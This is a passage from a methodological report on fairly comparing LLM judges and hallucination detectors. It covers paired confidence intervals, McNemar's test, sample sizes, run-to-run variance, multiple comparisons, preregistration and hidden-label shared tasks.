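An evaluator can also do better because it uses more calls, money or time. A detector that asks a model the same question five times should be compared with a judge that may also run five times and take a vote. Calls, money and time cannot all be equal, because one call to GPT-6 costs as much as 277 calls to JEV. Whoever makes the claim has to choose the limit that matters to buyers and compare evaluators within it. For example, among the hosted judges that cost less than $1 per 1,000 verdicts, JEV was the most accurate on all three public tasks that Li and colleagues used.

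They also tested a combination that accepts JEV's verdict when its confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise uses GPT-6's. On 4,850 items, it scored 90.2% at a third of GPT-6's price, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6 alone. To check that JEV's confidence was responsible, they also chose the items to send to GPT-6 at random, at the same expected cost. That scored 89.0%, so choosing items by confidence added about 1.2 points at equal cost.

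The saving looks largest beside GPT-6 because GPT-6 was the most expensive judge in the study, though not the most accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.1% on the same items at half the price, so the combination is about a third cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.9 points less accurate. A better argument for the method is that pairing JEV with GPT-5.6 Sol gave 91.2% at about a third of the price of GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

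A judge with a low median delay can still be slow on some pairs. In a live run on 510 pairs, the combination with GPT-6 had a median delay of 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 alone. But one pair in twenty still took more than 4.26 seconds, only slightly less than the 4.49 for GPT-6 alone, because difficult pairs need both judges.

### Access to model internals and OpenHalDet

*OpenHalDet* groups its 16 detection methods by the information they use. Black-box detectors use only the text, gray-box detectors also use the probabilities of the words, and white-box detectors use the model's internal activity. A buyer whose chatbot runs on a closed commercial model usually can't install a white-box detector, however well it scores.

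Researchers had tested these methods under very different conditions. SelfCheckGPT's developers used biographies written by GPT-3, while HaloScope's used four sets of questions and models from the Llama 2 and OPT families. The new benchmark puts all 16 through one pipeline covering 17 datasets:

| Part of the test | What the pipeline fixes | What remains a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Every detector scores the same ones | Which models write them (here open Llama and Qwen models) |
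| Repeated answers | Five per question, with the same settings | Whether five are enough for each method |
| Labels | GPT-4o mini supplies them, and refusals are left out | Whether another labeller would give the same ranking |
| Data | 60% for training, 20% for validation, 20% for testing | The random split, of which there is only one |
| Internal activity | An average over the words of the answer, by default | Whether a method works better on another part |
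| Metric | AUROC, with running time reported separately | The threshold a buyer would use |

This removes many accidental differences, but the methods still don't have equal setups. SAPLMA trains on labelled answers from the dataset it is tested on, while perplexity uses no labels. On questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA had an average AUROC of 81.0, against 76.0 for perplexity, and its score reflects those labels as well as its access to the model. Access alone doesn't guarantee a high score, since one white-box method averaged 75.5 on Llama 3.2 3B and another averaged 56.7. None of the 16 methods is a current general-purpose judge, the baseline most buyers would want to see.

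A shared pipeline can spread one mistake across many results. Perplexity and LN-entropy have identical scores to two decimal places in five of the 16 results for Qwen models. This looks like a mix-up, because perplexity uses a single answer and LN-entropy uses several. The main table also has no AUROC below 50, the level of guessing. More than 30 of its roughly 540 scores lie between 50 and 52, so chance alone should have put some just below 50. The most likely explanation is that the pipeline reverses a detector's scores when they rank answers the wrong way round, which a buyer could not do without knowing the labels. The code is public, so readers can check for both problems.

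### A checklist for the setup

1. Include the strongest simple alternative. At present that is a current general-purpose model with a clear prompt, tried with and without worked examples.

2. Test the real product, in its current version. If that is impossible, call the result "our reimplementation of the published method", and first check that the rebuilt version reproduces a score its developers reported.

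3. Give every evaluator the same development data and the same number of attempts at choosing a prompt and a threshold. Publish the prompts.

4. Decide in advance how to treat failed outputs and refusals. Investigate any competitor that scores near or below guessing.

5. Report the number of calls, the cost per 1,000 verdicts, and both the typical and the slowest delays. Say which evaluators needed labelled training data or access to a model's internals.

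6. Run all the evaluators in the same few days, record the exact versions, and save the raw outputs. Repeat a small fixed set of items at the start and the end to detect changes in hosted models.

7. Ask the rivals to approve their own configuration before the test. Send them the task description, the prompt, the settings and some development examples, but not the test items, and give them a deadline such as two weeks. If a rival proposes a different setup within the agreed budget, use it, and report the original one too. If a rival doesn't reply or refuses to approve anything, say so next to its score.

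## Measuring the gap with confidence intervals and enough data

Even a fair comparison gives only an estimate of the gap between two evaluators, because another sample of the same kind of items would give a somewhat different gap. Few AI papers estimate how much the gap would vary. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

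### Comparing two evaluators item by item

Suppose evaluators A and B judge the same 1,000 items:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 820 | 60 | 880 |
| A wrong | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

A scores 88% and B scores 86%, a gap of 2.0 points. The claim is about the gap, so the gap needs its own confidence interval. Separate 95% intervals on the two scores run from 86.0% to 90.0% for A and from 83.8% to 88.2% for B. Many readers would conclude from the overlap that the test found no difference, but overlap alone doesn't show that.

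The usual formula for two separate samples squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root, which gives an interval of about −0.9 to 4.9 points. That would be correct if A and B had judged different items. Here they judged the same items. Both were right on 820 and both were wrong on 80, and none of those 900 items affects the gap. A new sample with more hard items would lower both scores and hardly change the difference between them.

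A paired comparison takes this into account. Each item counts as +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise, so the average is the gap. If *b* items favour A, *c* favour B and there are *n* in total:

standard error = √[(b + c) − (b − c)² / n] / n

With counts of 60 and 40 out of 1,000 items, the standard error is √99.6 / 1,000, or just under 1 percentage point. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from 0.04 to 3.96 points. An unpaired test would need about 2.3 times as many items to be this precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the improvement "free" because the paired test uses the same data.

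McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If A and B were equally good, each of the 100 items on which only one is right would be equally likely to favour either. The test statistic is:

z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0

This gives a p-value of 0.046, the approximate chance that two equally good evaluators would produce a split at least this uneven. The exact version of the test gives 0.057, the chance that 100 tosses of a fair coin split 60 to 40 or more unevenly. The result is borderline because the two p-values fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting a single wrong label could change the split to 59 to 41, and the interval would then include zero.

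A common rule is to use the exact test when fewer than 25 items separate the evaluators and a corrected approximation otherwise. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows this rule. The corrected approximation also gives 0.057 here. The claimant should choose which version to use before seeing the results.

*HalluClean* (2025) publishes the counts needed to calculate a paired interval. It compares a hallucination detector built on GPT-3.5 with GPT-3.5 asked directly. On 400 question-answering items, the detector alone was right on 112 and plain GPT-3.5 alone on 83. The detector's accuracy was therefore 7.3 points higher, with a p-value of 0.045 and a paired interval from about 0.4 to 14.1 points. On another task with 400 items, the counts were 84 and 71, and the interval, from −2.8 to 9.3 points, includes zero. The two methods gave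 different verdicts on 49% of the items in the first task and 39% in the second, so 400 items were too few to measure either gap precisely.

If the claimant doesn't publish the counts, a reader can still bound the share of items on which exactly one evaluator is right. It is at least the gap and at most the sum of the two error rates. With about 6,500 examples, Quotient AI's 1.3-point lead on HalluMix is distinguishable from zero if that share is below about 29%. The share would be about 30% if the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated, but detectors usually share some mistakes, which lowers it, so chance probably doesn't explain the lead. But a confidence interval accounts only for chance in drawing the items, not for how the lead depends on the mix of tasks.

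### How many items a test needs

A claimant can estimate the necessary size of a paired test with one formula:

items = 7.84 × share of items on which exactly one evaluator is right / gap²

The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². An observed gap of 1.96 standard errors is just large enough for the interval to exclude zero. If the true gap were exactly that size, about half of all tests would fall short of it by chance. If the true gap were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of tests would exclude zero. The formula is a simple case of one Miller gives for language-model tests in general.

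| True gap | 5% share | 10% share | 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,680 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 5 points | 157 | 314 | 628 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. In the example above, the share was 10%, so a test of 1,000 items had only about a 52% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points. Researchers usually have to estimate the share from a small pilot. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) did this kind of sample-size calculation before comparing two detectors, and used 1,734 code snippets.

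Labels are the main expense. At the prices quoted earlier, 7,840 verdicts from GPT-6 Astra cost about $94, but three people labelling every item would have to produce 23,520 labels. If the verdicts are yes or no and only the accuracy gap matters, the claimant can use the same shortcut as when rechecking labels, running both evaluators on all 7,840 items and having people label only the 784 or so on which they differ.

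### Items that share a source

The formulas so far assume that the items are independent. Test sets often contain several items about the same document, and if A misreads a contract, it may get every item about that contract wrong. Suppose the 1,000 items come from 200 documents with five items each, and the differences between A and B have a correlation of 0.25 within a document. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.25, or 2, and the interval widens to between −0.8 and 4.8 points.

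Clustered standard errors account for correlation between items from the same document. The analyst subtracts the average gap from each item's difference, adds up the results within each document, squares each document's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of items. Miller applied the single-model version to DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one, so the questions were about as informative as 1,030 independent ones. The effect on a paired gap may be smaller, because a passage that is hard for both evaluators lowers both scores and so changes the difference between them less.

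FaithBench clearly needs this adjustment because it has ten summaries of each passage. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of code generation, adjusts by resampling 304 whole queries instead of individual rows. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases of one question. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

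### Judges that vary between runs

A judge can give different verdicts on the same item even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from its output. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on fixed sets of answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%.

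Other studies found a similar spread. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), JEV changed its verdict at least once in five runs on about 3% of chemistry items, always where its probability was close to 0.5. A language-model judge called Luna repeated its verdict on only 71 of 82 items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needs 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs.

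Many of these changes cancel out in a total. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning an unchanged Arena-Hard evaluation changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by only about a point. In Ayyagari's tests, the models at the top of Gemini's ranking stayed the same in all ten runs. Yet four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs in that ranking of ten models were too close to separate, mostly because the test had too few prompts, which more runs would not fix.

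Randomness between runs matters more in a paired comparison of two judges, because pairing largely cancels the effect of item difficulty but not the randomness. Suppose A and B each change 5% of their verdicts between any two runs. Those changes account for about half of the variance in the 1,000-item example. If the claimant runs both judges five times and averages each judge's results for every item, the interval narrows from ±1.96 to about ±1.51 points. Using 1.7 times as many items would narrow it by the same amount, but would require new labels. For a judge whose verdicts change as little between runs as Haiku's, repeating the test would waste money.

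The five runs must be averaged into one result per item, not counted as 5,000 items. A majority vote of the runs is a different evaluator, which costs five times as much and needs its own test. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. At a lower temperature, a judge that was right 60% of the time on one item may always be right on it, and a judge that was right 40% of the time may always be wrong. This turns variation between runs, which averaging can reduce, into variation between items, which it can't.

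Repeating a judge's scoring doesn't remove its bias either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found judges that were consistent but too harsh or too lenient. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, averaged six judges' scores for 860 student essays on four topics. The scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained human raters' scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47), even though agreement with people had looked reassuring (kappa = 0.66). If a judge supplies the labels, they have to be corrected with human labels, as described earlier, before any confidence interval is calculated.

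### Balanced accuracy, F1 and AUROC

To calculate an interval for the gap in balanced accuracy, the analyst finds the paired standard error of the sensitivity gap on the faulty answers and of the specificity gap on the sound ones, then takes half the square root of the sum of their squares as the combined standard error. If only 100 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and exactly one evaluator is right on 10% of each group, the interval is about ±3.3 points, compared with ±1.96 for plain accuracy. The rarer group limits the precision, so a test meant for balanced accuracy should include more faulty answers than a random sample would. The analyst can then weight the results to restore the natural base rate where it matters.

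F1 has no such simple formula, so the usual method is the bootstrap. The analyst draws 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and calculates the gap between the two evaluators' F1 scores on that draw. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the gaps forms the interval. The analyst must score both evaluators on the same draw each time, as in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), or the benefit of pairing is lost.

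The bootstrap also works for AUROC, but DeLong's method is faster. For each faulty answer, the analyst finds the share of sound answers that score lower under detector A, and subtracts the same share under B. For each sound answer, the analyst does the reverse, with the share of faulty answers that score higher. Then:

standard error² = variance over faulty answers / number of faulty answers + variance over sound answers / number of sound answers

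If both sets of differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the interval is ±0.041 with 100 faulty and 900 sound answers, and ±0.025 with 500 of each.

PARALLAX gives no confidence interval for the difference between two scores. Hussain and Kantarcioglu justify its 0.05 limit for flagging a detector by arguing that a smaller advantage over the control can't be distinguished from zero, but they base this on the intervals around individual scores, whose average half-width was 0.024. Even without pairing, the interval on the difference between two such scores would be about ±0.034, so an advantage of 0.04 could well be real. The 0.004 gap between the two best detectors on HaluBench, however, is no evidence that either is better.

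### Tests with few items

The ordinary formulas rely on a normal approximation, which can fail badly in small tests. Suppose that in a 20-item test, A is right on four items that B gets wrong, and B is never right where A is wrong. The paired formula gives a gap of 20 points with an interval from 2.5 to 37.5, which excludes zero, but the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.125, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

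The Bonett–Price interval handles such cases better. It uses the same calculation but first adds one imaginary item to each evaluator's wins, which adds two to the total. This gives an interval from −2.3 to 38.6 points. If the two evaluators had never differed on the 20 items, the ordinary interval would have no width, while the Bonett–Price interval would be about ±12.6 points.

The bootstrap has the same weakness as the ordinary formula. If a sample contains no item on which only B is right, no redraw of it will contain one. In Arawjo's simulations, ordinary bootstrap intervals that should have contained the true gap 95% of the time did so only 63% of the time with 15 right-or-wrong items and 89% of the time with 100. The simulations included deliberately lopsided cases, and on samples from real benchmarks the figures were 83% and 95.5%. Arawjo advises against the bootstrap below 100 items,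 which is a sensible default even if it is overcautious for some data. Bonett–Price intervals contained the true gap at least 96% of the time at every size tested, but were somewhat too wide.

Suppose a frontier model also got 88 of AI Seer's 90 test cases right, but the two it missed were not the two the citation checker missed. The Bonett–Price interval on the gap would be about ±5.2 points, so the checker could still be 5 points worse. It would be fair to report that no difference was found, but saying that the checker matches the model would require stronger evidence.

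*PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) makes this mistake explicitly. It compares a judge's verdicts with human ones in 15 settings, finds a significant difference in one, and concludes that the judge is "statistically equivalent" to people for one of the systems tested. The published p-values and differences are consistent with tests of 100 items in which the judge and the humans disagreed on only six to eight. If eight disagreements split six to two, the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 percentage points. The judge may be as good as the humans, but tests this small could easily have missed a bias of several points.

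### Averages over datasets and systems

Anyone who averages results over several datasets has to decide whether the interval should cover only those datasets or others like them. Suppose A leads B by 6 points on one dataset and 1 on another and trails by 1 on a third, each with a standard error of 1 point. The average lead is 2 points. The interval for the average lead on those three datasets is 0.9 to 3.1. For datasets like them in general, the three gaps are the only evidence, and the interval is −7 to 11. Most buyers have their own data, so the wider interval is more relevant to them.

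Researchers earlier judged metrics for summaries by how well each metric's ranking of summarisation systems correlated with human ratings, usually without reporting a confidence interval. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) calculated the missing intervals in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. For ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, the interval for the correlation across 16 systems ran from −0.09 to 0.84. This means ROUGE-2 could put anywhere from 9% to 54% of pairs of systems in the wrong order.

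Only two of the newer metrics, BERTScore and QAEval, did significantly better than ROUGE in some settings. Nearly all the confidence intervals overlapped, and Deutsch and colleagues found these differences only by testing the gaps between metrics directly.

They also checked whether the intervals held for new systems and new articles. When they resampled only the articles, 95% intervals for the system rankings contained the new result 58 to 70% of the time. Resampling both raised this to 82 to 98%. Evidence that one judge ranks chatbots better than another therefore depends on the number of chatbots as well as the number of answers, and a test with thousands of answers from nine chatbots is still a small test of ranking.

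A follow-up, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), found a partial remedy that requires no new human ratings. People had rated only some of each system's summaries, and earlier tests had calculated the metrics on that same subset. Running the metrics on the whole test set gave steadier scores and narrower intervals.

*HalluScan* (2026) compared hallucination detectors and found that four of eight tested differences in AUROC were significant. It calculated each confidence interval from nine combinations of model and subject, which is too few for the bootstrap it used. With nine combinations, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test adjusted for eight comparisons would show a significant difference only if one detector won in all nine.

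### Many evaluators at once

Seven detectors make 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good, about one pair would still differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0024 here. *C2-Faith* (2026) uses it with McNemar's test to compare judges. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with that same threshold, the next smallest with 0.05/20, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection against false positives and finds at least as many differences.

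The correction needed for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. To support "Our detector beats all six rivals", all six comparisons must be significant, but each can use the ordinary 5% limit. If the claim is false, at least one rival is as good as the detector, and the chance that the test wrongly finds the detector better than that rival is at most 5%. The claim "Our detector beats some of its rivals" needs a correction for all six comparisons, because any one of them could be significant by chance.

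Leaderboards seldom show which differences in rank are real. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that its judge's scores varied between runs by about as much as the typical gap between neighbouring models. It recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

### Software for the calculations

Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, released with the September 2026 paper, chooses methods suited to small tests. The user supplies a spreadsheet with one row per item and evaluator, and the package picks an interval and a test according to the type of score:

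| Score for each item | Interval on the paired gap | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Bonett–Price | McNemar, mid-p version |
| Any value from 0 to 1 | t interval on a log-odds scale | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Bayesian interval | Wilcoxon signed-rank |

The mid-p version of the exact test gives the observed split only half weight, which makes it less strict. In the 1,000-item example, these methods give an interval from 0.02 to 3.97 points and a p-value of 0.046. For several evaluators, the package widens the intervals with the Šidák correction, which is slightly less strict than the related Bonferroni correction. For p-values, it uses Shaffer's method in the smallest tests and generally Romano–Wolf in tests with 30 or more items. Romano–Wolf can detect more differences because it accounts for the correlation between comparisons that share items.

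In one demonstration, Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting support tickets, drawing 20 tickets at a time from a set of 120. The prompt with the highest score was an inferior one 43% of the time. Arawjo also computed bootstrap intervals for the gaps between all 28 pairs of prompts. At least one interval missed the true gap in about 90% of draws, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. With evalstats, this happened in 0.6% of draws.

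The intervals were wider than necessary, since their miss rate was 0.6% and 5% would be acceptable. As a result, 20 tickets were enough to rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws. With 80 tickets, this rose to 97%.

The package gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. It works with averages such as accuracy, and Arawjo lists F1 as a possible addition. The paper does not report tests of the package's intervals for repeated runs. *evalci* (2026) describes another Python library, with clustered standard errors and a calculator for the number of items needed. Its multiple-comparison tool corrects for every pair of models, including pairs the user might not report.

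### A detectable gap and a useful one

Statistical significance means only that the gap is probably not zero. Whether it is worth paying for depends on the smallest improvement that would change the buyer's decision. The next table uses a minimum of 1 point and assumes that exactly one evaluator is right on 10% of the items:

| Items | Gap in points | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
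| 400 | 5.0 | 1.9 to 8.1 | Better, and by enough to matter |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.04 to 3.96 | Probably better, perhaps not by enough |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | −1.6 to 2.4 | Undecided |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Better, but not by enough |

For a company that checks 10,000 answers a month, the 2.0-point gap means between 4 and 396 more correct verdicts a month. A gain near the low end would be too small to justify changing suppliers.

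To show that a gap exceeds some minimum, the claimant should put the difference between the gap and that minimum into the sample-size formula. If A is really 5 points better than B, 314 items will usually be enough to show that A is better at all. Showing that A is at least 3 points better takes about 1,960 items, because the true gap is only 2 points above the minimum. The same formula works for non-inferiority. If a cheap judge is really as good as an expensive one, showing that it is less than 2 points worse also takes about 1,960 items, and showing that it is less than 1 point worse takes 7,840.

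## Fixing the plan in advance and publishing what others need to check it

A confidence interval means what it says only if the claimant chose the comparison before seeing the results. Most claimants can choose among several datasets, metrics, thresholds and prompts, and each option is another chance to win by luck. If two evaluators are equally good, a test at the 5% level still finds a significant difference one time in 20. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such result is:

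1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If two judges are equally good, a two-sided test at the 5% level will still find a significant difference in favor of the claimant's judge 2.5% of the time. Over 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Five datasets, two metrics and two ways of treating refusals make 20 comparisons. These would overlap, so the true chance would be below 40%, but a reader who sees only the winning comparison will assume it was 2.5%.

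Picking the best of several prompts has a similar effect. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and their scores vary independently. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy. For a judge that is right 88% of the time, one standard error on 1,000 items is about 1 point, so the top-scoring prompt will look about 1.6 points better than it is.

In reality, all ten prompts face the same items, so their scores rise and fall together. If any two prompts differ in whether they are right on 10% of the items, picking the best of the ten adds about 1.1 points to the score. This smaller gain still produces false wins because a paired test can detect smaller differences. The best of ten has about a 14% chance of a statistically significant win over an equally good rival with a single prompt. The claimant can avoid this by choosing the prompt on development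 data and running only that prompt on the test items.

This can happen without anyone trying every option. Suppose only A is right on 58 items and only B is right on 42, which gives a p-value of 0.11. The claimant then rereads the items A got wrong and finds some of them ambiguous. Removing ten ambiguous items, eight that only B got right and two that only A got right, leaves 56 to 34 and a p-value of 0.02. Each removal may be defensible, but the claimant would probably not have looked for ambiguous items if the first result had been significant.

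How a question is framed can matter even more. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how often people repost a social media message. Models that predict whether a message will get at least ten reposts can be right nearly 100% of the time, because few messages do, but models that predict the number of reposts explain only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result, as a success.

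### A plan, filled in

Preregistration means making a dated public record of the hypothesis, data and analysis before seeing the results. Websites such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted store and date these plans. The next table shows an invented plan for testing a claim like the earlier one, that a detector beats a judge at finding unfaithful news summaries.

| Item | Entry in the plan | What the claimant can no longer do |
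|---|---|---|
| Claim | Detector A is better than judge B at identifying summaries with at least one statement the article does not support | Switch to a task that A happens to win |
| Metric and margin | Balanced accuracy, with A ahead by more than 3 points | Switch metrics, or advertise a trivial lead |
| Data | 1,400 articles from January 2027, drawn at random from four named newspapers; each of five named chatbots summarises 280; no article appears twice | Drop a newspaper or chatbot on which A does badly |
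| Labels | Three annotators with no stake in the result label every sentence without seeing any verdicts; the majority decides | Recheck only the items that A lost |
| Prompts | Up to five configurations of each evaluator, tried on 500 separate summaries; B's maker may propose some of B's | Tune A on the test items, or neglect B |
| Versions | A 2.1 and the dated version of B, both run from 1 to 3 February | Rerun the test until A wins |
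| Thresholds | For A, the score with the best balanced accuracy on the 500 development summaries; B answers yes or no | Adjust the threshold after seeing the labels |
| Exclusions | Empty summaries only, replaced before either evaluator runs; after two retries, a failed output counts as a wrong verdict | Find reasons to remove awkward items |
| Test | A 95% paired interval on the gap; A passes if the whole interval is above 3 points | Try several tests and report the kindest |
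| Stopping rule | One analysis, when all 1,400 labels are in | Stop as soon as A is ahead |
| Publication | Full results by 30 April, whoever wins | Bury a loss |

The number of summaries comes from the calculation in the previous section. Suppose we estimate from a pilot that 20% of summaries are faulty, and that exactly one evaluator is right on 10% of the faulty summaries and 10% of the sound ones. The test would then have about 280 faulty and 1,120 sound summaries, and the interval on the balanced-accuracy gap would be about ±2.1 points. If A's true lead is 6 points, A has about an 80% chance of passing. If the true lead is 4 points, A will probably fail even though the claim is true. The claimant should know this before paying for labels.

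The stopping rule matters because each extra check of the results is another chance to find a false difference. If two evaluators are equally good, and someone tests them at the 5% level after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result, they will find a false difference about 14% of the time. Someone who needs to check early can use a stricter threshold at each check, provided the plan says so.

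The plan should also fix the wording of each possible conclusion. For example, if the interval for A's lead runs from 1 to 5 points, the claimant could write "A is better, by an uncertain amount". If the interval includes zero, the claimant could write only "this test did not show which is better". Anything else the claimant notices, such as a large lead on long articles, can go in the report as an exploratory finding that needs its own test.

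### Few evaluator comparisons follow such a plan

Preregistration is common in medicine and psychology. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces its modern form to parapsychology, where a journal editor introduced it in the 1970s to make experiments more rigorous. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that most judges and detectors come from, have hardly used it. For *Preregistering NLP research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer searched the field's main archive for the term and found four papers, only two of which shared a preregistration of their own.

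The proposed lists of questions for researchers to answer in advance differ by kind of study. For an experiment, the researcher states the hypothesis, settings, data and metrics, and how familiar they already are with the data. For an attempt to reproduce someone else's result, the questions include what margin of error counts as success and how long the original researchers have to answer queries. Someone who rebuilds a competitor's judge or detector from its publication to compare it with their own could use both lists.

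Van Miltenburg and colleagues also argue for registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results. This does more to get unfavorable results published than filing a plan on a website. But it takes longer, and in 2021 they knew of no NLP journal that offered it.

Hofman and colleagues split the plan into two forms. The researcher completes the first before training a model, stating the question, data, metrics and baselines. The researcher completes the second after development but before the test, recording the final model, any changes to the first form, and whether anyone has already looked at the test data. This suits the maker of a detector, who can decide how to test it before knowing which version will be ready.

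Hofman and colleagues tried the forms on six doctoral students in 90-minute sessions. Each student filled in the forms, built a model that predicts depression in teenagers, and then gave an interview. Several had to be reminded to commit to one way of handling the data. One preferred a different way of filling in missing values after training began, but kept to the original choice because of the plan. Five of the six saw benefits in the procedure. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three described going back to the test data, so filling in the forms had evidently not taught them why the test set should be used only once.

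Preregistered comparisons of AI evaluators are still very rare. One is *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the November 2026 study that compared five judges with human votes. The researchers first tried their procedure on 1,000 contests, found that a limit on response length was cutting off some verdicts, and raised it. They then froze the prompt, hypotheses and analysis code before requesting any verdict on the 4,000 contests that would count.

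Their first hypothesis was that judges would agree poorly with individual votes but still rank the chatbots much as people do. For the ranking, they required a median correlation above 0.8, where 1 means an identical order. The result was 0.67, so the hypothesis failed. If they hadn't recorded a threshold in advance, they could easily have called 0.67 good agreement, especially since earlier studies had led people to expect good agreement. Leaving out the worst judge would have raised the median to 0.78, and a threshold chosen afterwards could have been set low enough for that to pass too.

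The researchers had registered six judges, but after seeing results from three, they dropped one of the others because they did not open another hosting account. They disclosed this, and readers can work out how much it matters from the five remaining correlations, which were 0.17, 0.67, 0.67, 0.89 and 0.89. Even if the missing judge had matched the human ranking perfectly, the median of six would have been 0.78, and the first hypothesis would still have failed.

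The missing judge matters more for the second hypothesis, that a conclusion is more likely to match the human one if judges from two companies agree on it. Agreement between two judges raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90% on average. If the sixth judge had behaved exactly like Claude Haiku, one of the two best judges, the gain would have shrunk from 9.8 points to about 7.3.

The paper does not name a public registry, but the researchers computed a hash of the frozen files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. A hash can prove that the files are unchanged, but it can prove when they existed only if an outsider recorded it at the time. Hofman and colleagues suggest saving the forms in a project's code repository, but the person who saves a file there can usually set its date. A claimant with a commercial interest should use an independent registry.

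### Contests with hidden labels

In a shared task, organisers publish test items, keep the labels secret and score the entrants' submissions. Entrants therefore can't tune on the test labels, and readers don't have to take their word for it. The SHROOM series does this for hallucination detection. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) describes the first contest, in which teams had to decide whether each output contained a hallucination. One track gave them access to the model that produced the output, and the other did not. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) covers a later edition on models that describe images, in English, French, Italian and Chinese.

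The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a similar contest for programs that score translations, and its organisers also commit to the task in public. The dated list of changes on the WMT (2025) task page shows that they announced the task on 17 April 2025, then added the description of the first subtask and postponed the deadlines on 17 May.

Contests and preregistration prevent different problems:

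| Problem | Preregistered comparison | Hidden-label contest |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on the test labels | Forbidden, but hard for outsiders to verify | Prevented, if entrants get few scored attempts |
| Choosing the metric afterwards | Prevented | Prevented in the official ranking, but not in advertisements |
| Running rivals badly | Visible in the plan | Prevented for teams that enter their own system |
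| Hiding a loss | Visible, if the plan is public | Prevented, if organisers publish every score |
| A lucky winner among many | Prevented, if the plan has one main comparison | Not prevented |
| Wrong labels, or data unlike the buyer's | Not prevented | Not prevented |

Luck matters more as the number of entrants grows. The 2024 SHROOM contest attracted 42 teams. If their detectors were equally good and had independent errors, the winner's score would on average be about 2.2 standard errors too high, a larger error than for the best of ten prompts. Organisers could correct this by rerunning the top few entries on a second hidden set. Only 27 of the 42 teams wrote a paper, so contest papers can also give a partial picture of the methods.

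A contest with several rankings can have several winners. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), large language models did well at scoring whole translation systems, while older metrics that compare a translation with a human reference did better on individual segments. An entrant from either group could truthfully advertise a win at WMT, so a buyer needs to know which ranking it won.

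Organisers are not always neutral either. Alon Lavie, the first author of the WMT findings, also co-wrote *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation Task* (Hrabal, Glembek and colleagues, 2025), which describes an entry. Google staff helped organise the contest, and Google Translate entered the systems described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025). Nothing suggests that either entry benefited. The field is small, and the people who know enough to run such a contest often build metrics themselves. But organisers should say who could see the hidden labels and whether any of those people worked on an entry.

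The SHROOM-Visions team partly did this by publishing a list of who did what. The list shows, for example, that one organiser both created Italian test data and implemented a baseline detector. Readers can take this into account when they interpret that baseline's score in Italian.

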